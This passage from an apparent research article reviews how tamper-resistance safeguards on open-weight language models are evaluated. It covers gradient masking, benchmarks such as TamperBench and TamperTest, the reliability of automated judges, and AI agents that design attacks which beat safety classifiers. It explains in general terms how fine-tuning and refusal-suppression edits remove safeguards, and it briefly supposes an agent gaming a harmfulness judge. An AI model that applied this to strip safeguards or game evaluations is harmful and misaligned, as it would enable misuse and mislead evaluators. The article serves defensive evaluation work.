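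Deterrence is a weaker argument. Rosati and colleagues expect that even a substantial training cost would deter only attackers with little skill and few resources, not a state developing weapons. Unskilled attackers are numerous, so deterring them would have some value, but they can download a copy from which someone else has removed the safeguard. If a skilled group spends $10,000 removing a safeguard and 1,000 people download the result, the cost is $10 per download, and the downloaders pay none of it.

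The remaining benefit is delay, since a safeguard that holds for a year or two gives governments and companies time to prepare other protections, such as screening orders for dangerous biological materials. But the released copy never changes, while computing gets cheaper. If the price of a given amount of training fell by a factor of four each year, a safeguard that costs $10,000 to break today would cost about $160 to break in three years. A safeguard that would still cost $10,000 to break in three years would have to cost $640,000 to break today.

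Capable AI assistants further weaken the arguments from deterrence and delay. Removing a safeguard takes computing power, data and expertise, and masking mainly increases the expertise needed. An attacker has to notice that the gradient has exploded, or that someone has added layers that cancel each other out, and then work out what to change. AI agents can already write and debug training code, and one that could run hundreds of variations unattended would do most of that work for an unskilled attacker. It wouldn't need to understand the defense if it could keep trying.

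Hosted assistants may refuse to help attackers, but much of the work looks like ordinary machine learning, and open-weight assistants have no provider that can refuse requests. Defenders can use the same assistants to search for weaknesses before a release, but attackers can keep searching after it with each new generation of assistants.

Rosati and colleagues mention that developers might layer gradient obfuscation on top of other defenses so that attacks take more effort. This might work for a while against today's casual attackers, but it adds the kind of effort that a better AI assistant would remove first. Defenses that rely on the model lacking the relevant knowledge should hold up longer, though an assistant could help collect and organize the missing material, and another open model that had learned the subject could supply it directly.

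## Tests that separate resistance from masking

If fine-tuning fails to make a safeguarded model harmful, the harmful weights may be far away, or the attack may have followed a poor gradient. Image researchers have five warning signs of a poor gradient, most of which rest on the principle that an attacker with more options should never do worse than one with fewer. The principle also holds for attacks on weights, but fine-tuning changes the model it attacks, so most of the signs can have causes other than masking.

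| Warning sign for images | Counterpart for weights | Possible cause other than masking |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | A short fine-tuning run beats a long one | Long training damages the model |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | An attack without gradients beats fine-tuning | Fine-tuning had a worse objective |
| An attack without limits fails | Fine-tuning with ample data never matches an undefended model | The data lack the missing knowledge |
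| Random search succeeds where gradients fail | Random changes to the weights succeed where fine-tuning fails | None obvious, but the search will almost never succeed |
| A larger budget doesn't help | More steps, data or trainable weights don't help | The attack has already recovered everything |

An attacker can save copies of the model during training and keep the best one. The first comparison should therefore use the best copy from each run. If it used the last copy, a long run could look worse just because training continued after the attack had succeeded.

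Varying the number of trainable weights gives a cleaner comparison. Full fine-tuning can reach any set of weights that low-rank fine-tuning can, so a low-rank attack should not succeed where a full one fails, but this happened against TAR. Such a gap seems unusual. Across the 21 models in *TamperBench*, full and low-rank fine-tuning on harmful data did about equally well, averaging 0.82 and 0.81 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Low-rank fine-tuning may also preserve a model's general abilities better, so an evaluator should check whether it has the same advantage on the undefended model.

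The closest counterpart to a black-box attack is a transfer attack, which learns a weight change on the undefended model and applies it to the defended one. If this works better than fine-tuning the defended model directly, the direct attack probably had a poor gradient. If it fails, the two models' weights may differ too much for the change to work. Attacks that edit the weights to suppress refusals are harder to interpret because they use information about how the model represents refusals, so they can beat fine-tuning even when the gradients are good.

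For an attack without limits, the natural comparison is a model that never learned the subject. If a safeguarded model takes longer to learn it than that model does, missing knowledge can't be the whole reason. The medical model that Glarou and Jaggi trained with both filtering and suppression is an example, though either real distance or masking could explain its slow relearning.

A failed random search is weak evidence, and repeating the attack with different random seeds is more informative. If runs that differ only in the order of the data produce very different results, small chance differences may determine whether the attack gets past an obstacle in the loss, as seems to have happened with TAR. Results on ordinary models can also vary with the seed, so the evaluator has to measure that variation on the undefended model too.

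Gomes calls the original signs of masking crude because most give only a yes or no, while masking comes in degrees. One of his measures for image classifiers compares the direction of the first gradient with a direction that leads to a high loss. For weights, an evaluator could compare the first gradient with the total change a successful attack makes to them. The two might align poorly in a model with billions of weights even without a defense, so the useful figure would be the difference in alignment between the defended and undefended models.

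### Threat models and stopping points

Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guidance calls for a threat model that covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to disprove or trivially false. For example, the claim that a model is tamper-resistant is trivially false if the attacker may retrain the whole model. They add that a threat model must not restrict the attacker's approach. It can limit how much an image may change, but it should not limit the attacker to 100 gradient steps, because few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

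Developers usually state the resistance of weight-level safeguards in training steps, but the number of steps in an attack depends on batch size as well as the amount of computation. An attacker can process 8,000 examples in 1,000 steps of eight examples or 100 steps of 80, with about the same amount of computation. Stating the attacker's budget in computing time, data and expert labor would leave the choice of batch size to the attacker.

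Carlini and colleagues recommend deciding when to stop an attack by plotting its success against the number of iterations until the curve levels off, then doubling the number to confirm that nothing changes. White-box attacks on common image data generally need between 100 and 1,000 iterations, but one defense required a million. The 72-run study of fine-tuning defenses showed that this advice matters for weight-level safeguards too.

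For a language model, the evaluator needs to plot both harmfulness and general capability against the amount of training. If harmfulness stays flat, it can mean either that the model is resistant or that the attack is stuck, so the evaluator needs to try different attacks as well as longer ones.

### A protocol and a worked example

An evaluator should fix the threat model and budget before the first run, then attack the safeguarded model and an undefended version of it in the same way. An attack that fails on both is a poor attack, and if it succeeds equally on both, the safeguard adds nothing against it. The evaluator should run each attack with several seeds and report the worst case as well as the average.

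In an invented example, a safeguarded model scores 26% on WMDP-Bio and 60% on a test of general knowledge. An evaluator runs one attack five times with different seeds. The same attack brings the undefended model to between 61% and 64% on WMDP-Bio every time.

| Run | WMDP-Bio | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 31% |
| 2 | 31% | 58% |
| 3 | 29% | 33% |
| 4 | 62% | 59% |
| 5 | 30% | 57% |

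The attacker keeps the model from run 4, which scores 62% on WMDP-Bio. It has as much hazardous knowledge as an undefended model and has lost almost no general ability. The average score of 35.8% is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the safeguard mostly held. Runs 1 and 3 broke the model, so their low scores don't show that the hazardous knowledge was out of reach. Only runs 2 and 5 look like resistance, and run 4 shows that the same amount of training could succeed. The next task is to find out why the other runs failed. If steadier training also brings them to about 62% without additional steps, masking is the best explanation.

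The safeguard still has some value in this example. If each run costs $50 and one in five succeeds, a successful attack costs $250 on average, compared with $50 on the undefended model.

Five seeds can miss an attack that works only some of the time. If an attack works 20% of the time, an evaluator needs 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Reporting only the best of many runs can make a failed attack look successful. If 40 attacked models all guess on a 100-question, four-choice test, the best score will be about 34%, so the evaluator should retest the top-scoring model on new questions.

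Evaluators also need to combine results from different attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an example as broken if any attack breaks it. Suppose one attack gets a model to fulfill 40 of 100 harmful requests and another gets it to fulfill a different 40. Each attack has a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who keeps both altered copies of the model can get answers to 80 requests.

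The attacks should be of different kinds, and at least one should involve no training, because attacks without training got past SEAM. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tests models after removing their safeguards, either by fine-tuning or by a direct edit that suppresses refusals. The edit takes less computation, and in their tests it preserved the quality of ordinary answers better than fine-tuning did.

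Finally, people outside the project should design attacks for the particular safeguard. Carlini and colleagues warn that researchers who spend a long time building a defense can easily assume that it works. They counted about one paper re-examining earlier defenses for every ten proposing new ones. Releasing the code and weights makes outside tests much easier. In the 2018 study, rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as evaluating them. Automated attacks can't yet replace outside testers. According to Nasr and colleagues, human experts still routinely break language models where existing automated attacks fail.

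The outside testers also need to show that their own attack works. The 2019 guidance suggests trying a new attack on defenses already known to be broken. For weight-level safeguards, SpecDef and the first version of TAR would be good test cases, because both are known to have masked gradients. An attack that can't break them is unlikely to detect masking in a new safeguard.

Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and expect some useless defenses to satisfy every item. The same is surely true of this protocol.

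### TamperBench

*TamperBench* automates much of such an evaluation. It assumes an attacker wants a model both harmful and capable. For each combination of model and attack, it tries 40 settings and reports the most harmful result among those that keep at least 90% of the model's original score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge. StrongREJECT, an automated judge, scores harmfulness from 0 to 1.

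Without the limit on capability loss, the settings that made Qwen3-8B look most harmful also reduced its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

Even with the limit, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on each of the 21 models. The most effective attack on 14 of them was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with jailbreak techniques. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with published defenses, including circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and TAR. TAR reduced the worst-case harmfulness score the most, by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

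That comparison exposes a weakness in the limit, which depends on the model's score before the attack. If a defense has already badly damaged a model, the attacked model can score very low and still count as capable, as an attacked TAR model does with an MMLU-Pro score of about 16%. Measuring the loss against the undefended model would fix this.

*TamperBench* also tested its own versions of seven defenses on three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. It then tuned the settings of two defenses against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, one of the two, Booster, reduced harmfulness under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength version of the attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every version of both defenses. Booster can therefore protect a model against a very small attack,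 and an accurate claim about that protection would state the attack's size.

The main limits of *TamperBench* are that it mostly tests models with under 8 billion parameters and that it focuses on refusals, which leaves out data filtering. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as vulnerable as smaller ones. The *TamperBench* abstract of February 2026 named Triplet as a leading defense, but the later conference version concludes that current defenses largely fail.

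### TamperTest and the tamper resistance integral

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure the whole course of an attack. They point out that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state. At regular points during fine-tuning they compute

score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

where t is the number of steps so far, safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. If a model gets 70% of the WMDP-Bio questions wrong and 60% of the general questions right, its score is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. The tamper resistance integral is the area under this score over the whole attack:

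integral of score(t) from t = 0 to t = T

The published values are all below 1, so they appear to be divided by the length T of the attack, which makes them averages.

Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models with four attacks of 500 steps each. Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model with no added defense, scored highest at 0.358. Llama 3 8B scored 0.321 with latent adversarial training, 0.297 with circuit breakers and 0.145 with TAR, which came last (the paper's text gives TAR's score as 0.161). They compared these with an undefended Llama 3.1, a later version, which scored 0.316. Each test had only 100 questions, so the difference between 0.321 and 0.316 is far too small to show that latent adversarial training helped.

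TAR came last because of its low capability, even though its average safety was 0.917, meaning it answered only about 8% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%, so a model that had merely lost the knowledge would do better. TAR probably failed to give a usable answer to most questions. Such failures raise the safety factor in the integral and lower the capability factor.

The product can also give two opposite failures the same score. A broken model with a safety of 0.9 and a capability of 0.2 scores 0.18, and so does a successfully attacked model with a safety of 0.3 and a capability of 0.6, which is much more dangerous. Averaging over time can similarly hide a late drop. A model that scores 0.5 for 400 steps and 0.1 for the last 100 averages 0.42, but the attacker keeps the final model, which scores 0.1. The integral is a reasonable summary of how long a safeguard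 delays an attack, as long as the safety and capability curves are shown next to it.

### Fitting a defense to the test

Once a benchmark is public, developers can train models against the attacks in it, as TAR does with one kind of attack. A developer could train against all nine attacks in *TamperBench* and get an excellent score without any protection against an attack outside the benchmark.

Work on prompt injection shows how much fixed attacks can overstate a defense's strength. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested defenses that researchers usually evaluate against a fixed set of hand-written attacks. On one AI agent, five defenses kept the success rate of the fixed attacks close to zero, but attacks adapted to the defenses worked against all of them except Progent. *AutoDojo* found that defenses built on system-level principles tended to hold up better.

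Benchmark designers can keep some attacks and data private and replace them regularly, but a good score is still best treated as a minimum requirement, like a good AutoAttack result for an image classifier. The search over 40 settings in *TamperBench* strengthens existing attacks but can't produce a new one for a new defense.

### How far to trust automated judges

Harmfulness scores also depend on the language model that assigns them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with people on 6,642 answers that four open-weight models gave to harmful requests under five kinds of attack. On balanced samples, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges did little better than chance. Agreement among judges did not help much, because on some requests they were nearly unanimous and wrong.

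These results overstate the problem for typical answers, because the sample included only answers that the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out plain refusals, which are easy to classify. But reported success rates count these same flagged answers, and the paper's counts imply that people considered only about 22% of them harmful, although it prints the percentages the other way round. One of the attacks tries up to 10,000 variations of each request, so false alarms add up. Answers from a fine-tuned model that complies openly are probably easier to judge.

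One suggested correction is to multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. A reported rate of 80% with a precision of 40% becomes 32%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after this correction. The correction does not account for harmful answers that the judge missed.

A judge's precision, the share of attacks it marks as successful that really are, may differ between defended and undefended models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test models with special defenses, but it suggests that the gibberish produced by circuit breakers may make judges less accurate. Suppose a judge reports a 60% success rate on both a defended and an undefended model, but its precision is 90% on the undefended one and 50% on the defended one. Removing false positives lowers the rates to 54%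 for the undefended model and 30% for the defended one, so the defense has a real benefit that is missing from the judge's scores. An evaluator should therefore have people label a sample of answers from each model.

### AI agents as adaptive attackers

Adaptive attacks take expert time, so it would help if AI agents could design them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests this on image defenses. The agent gets a defense's code and 1,000 pictures, and has to fool the classifier by altering each picture within a fixed limit. The benchmark contains 24 defenses that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises and 51 implementations from real research code. A combination of the strongest agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real implementations. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real ones.

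In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the best agent got 31 of the 51 real defenses running in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable, and broke 11. When a defense had obfuscated gradients that pointed in useless directions, the agents never found the remedy. Such agents would therefore be bad at determining whether a safeguard masks its gradients.

Agents did much better a year later. In *Claudini* (2026), they started from a library of more than 30 published methods and designed new attack algorithms, which they improved over about 100 rounds. One target was an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe. The best new algorithm made it classify 80% of held-out dangerous requests as safe, compared with 48% for the best existing method. Against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection, the agents' best algorithm succeeded every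 time, while the best earlier method reached 82% even after an automated search for its best settings. The agents had developed this algorithm on other models and for a different task.

Most of the agents' progress in *Claudini* came from combining and tuning known methods, and new ideas were rare. The agents also did much worse without the library. *Claudini* still proposes making agent-designed attacks the minimum standard for testing defenses, and its results support this. They also show that tuning the settings of existing attacks is a weaker test than letting an agent redesign them.

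The *Claudini* attacks changed only the model's input, not its weights. Extending the approach to fine-tuning seems feasible, since *TamperBench* already provides a library of attacks and a way to score them. Each trial would take more compute because it involves training a model. The agent could also cheat more easily. If rewarded for a high harmfulness score, it could find answers that the judge wrongly rates as harmful, and if rewarded for WMDP-Bio accuracy, it could teach the model tricks for multiple-choice tests. Evaluators would need human checks and questions that the agent had never seen. They should also start with safeguards that experts have already broken, to test whether the agent can find a known case of masking.

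### Assuming that the safeguard will fail

A developer can also measure how dangerous a model is without its safeguards, on the assumption that attackers will remove them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss. They considered a skilled attacker who could spend over a million dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model, first to stop it from refusing and then to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

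Refusals fell almost to zero, and gpt-oss kept its general abilities. After the specialized training, it still did worse overall than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. Its biology scores were generally the best among the open-weight models tested, but by small margins. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing open models, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They had not given the other open-weight models the same training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated the added risk.

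If several developers compare new models with existing ones, each release can pass because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, but the total increase in danger can still become large. An absolute threshold, such as OpenAI's "High" level, avoids this.

A developer who measures the fine-tuned model doesn't need to estimate how long a safeguard will last, but masking can still distort the result. The developer's fine-tuning is an attack, and if the safeguard masks gradients, the model will seem less dangerous than it is. The developer can avoid this by fine-tuning a copy saved before the safeguard was added. Outside testers usually don't have that copy, so the developer would have to run the test or give them access.

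Dombrowski and colleagues propose an estimate that takes less work. They multiply a model's accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects by the share of dangerous requests it fulfills, and call the change in this product after the safeguards are removed the safety gap. If accuracy is 70% and removal raises compliance from 5% to 95%, the product rises from 3.5% to 66.5%. They found that the gap widened with size in models from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. The measure exaggerates the danger of models with little dangerous knowledge, because a model that guesses on every four-choice question and complies with every request scores 25%, so subtracting the score for guessing would help.

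### Ratings like those for safes

Qi and colleagues compare safeguards with safes, which suggests a way to report the results. A safe's TL-15 rating specifies the attacker, the tools and the time. A similar claim for a safeguard might be that none of nine kinds of attack, run 14 times each with up to $5,000 of computing per run, raised WMDP-Bio accuracy above 35% while preserving 90% of the undefended model's general ability. Another tester can disprove such a claim with one successful run within the stated budget.

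Burglary ratings for safes are an imperfect model for safeguard ratings. Fifteen minutes of resistance is useful in a safe because an alarm can bring the police, but nobody is watching when an attacker fine-tunes a downloaded model. A burglar has to open each safe separately, while one person can break a safeguard and share the result. Attack methods for language models also improve much faster than burglary tools, so a rating needs a date and should expire unless new tests confirm it. Later testers can attack the released weights with newer methods and publish a lower rating.
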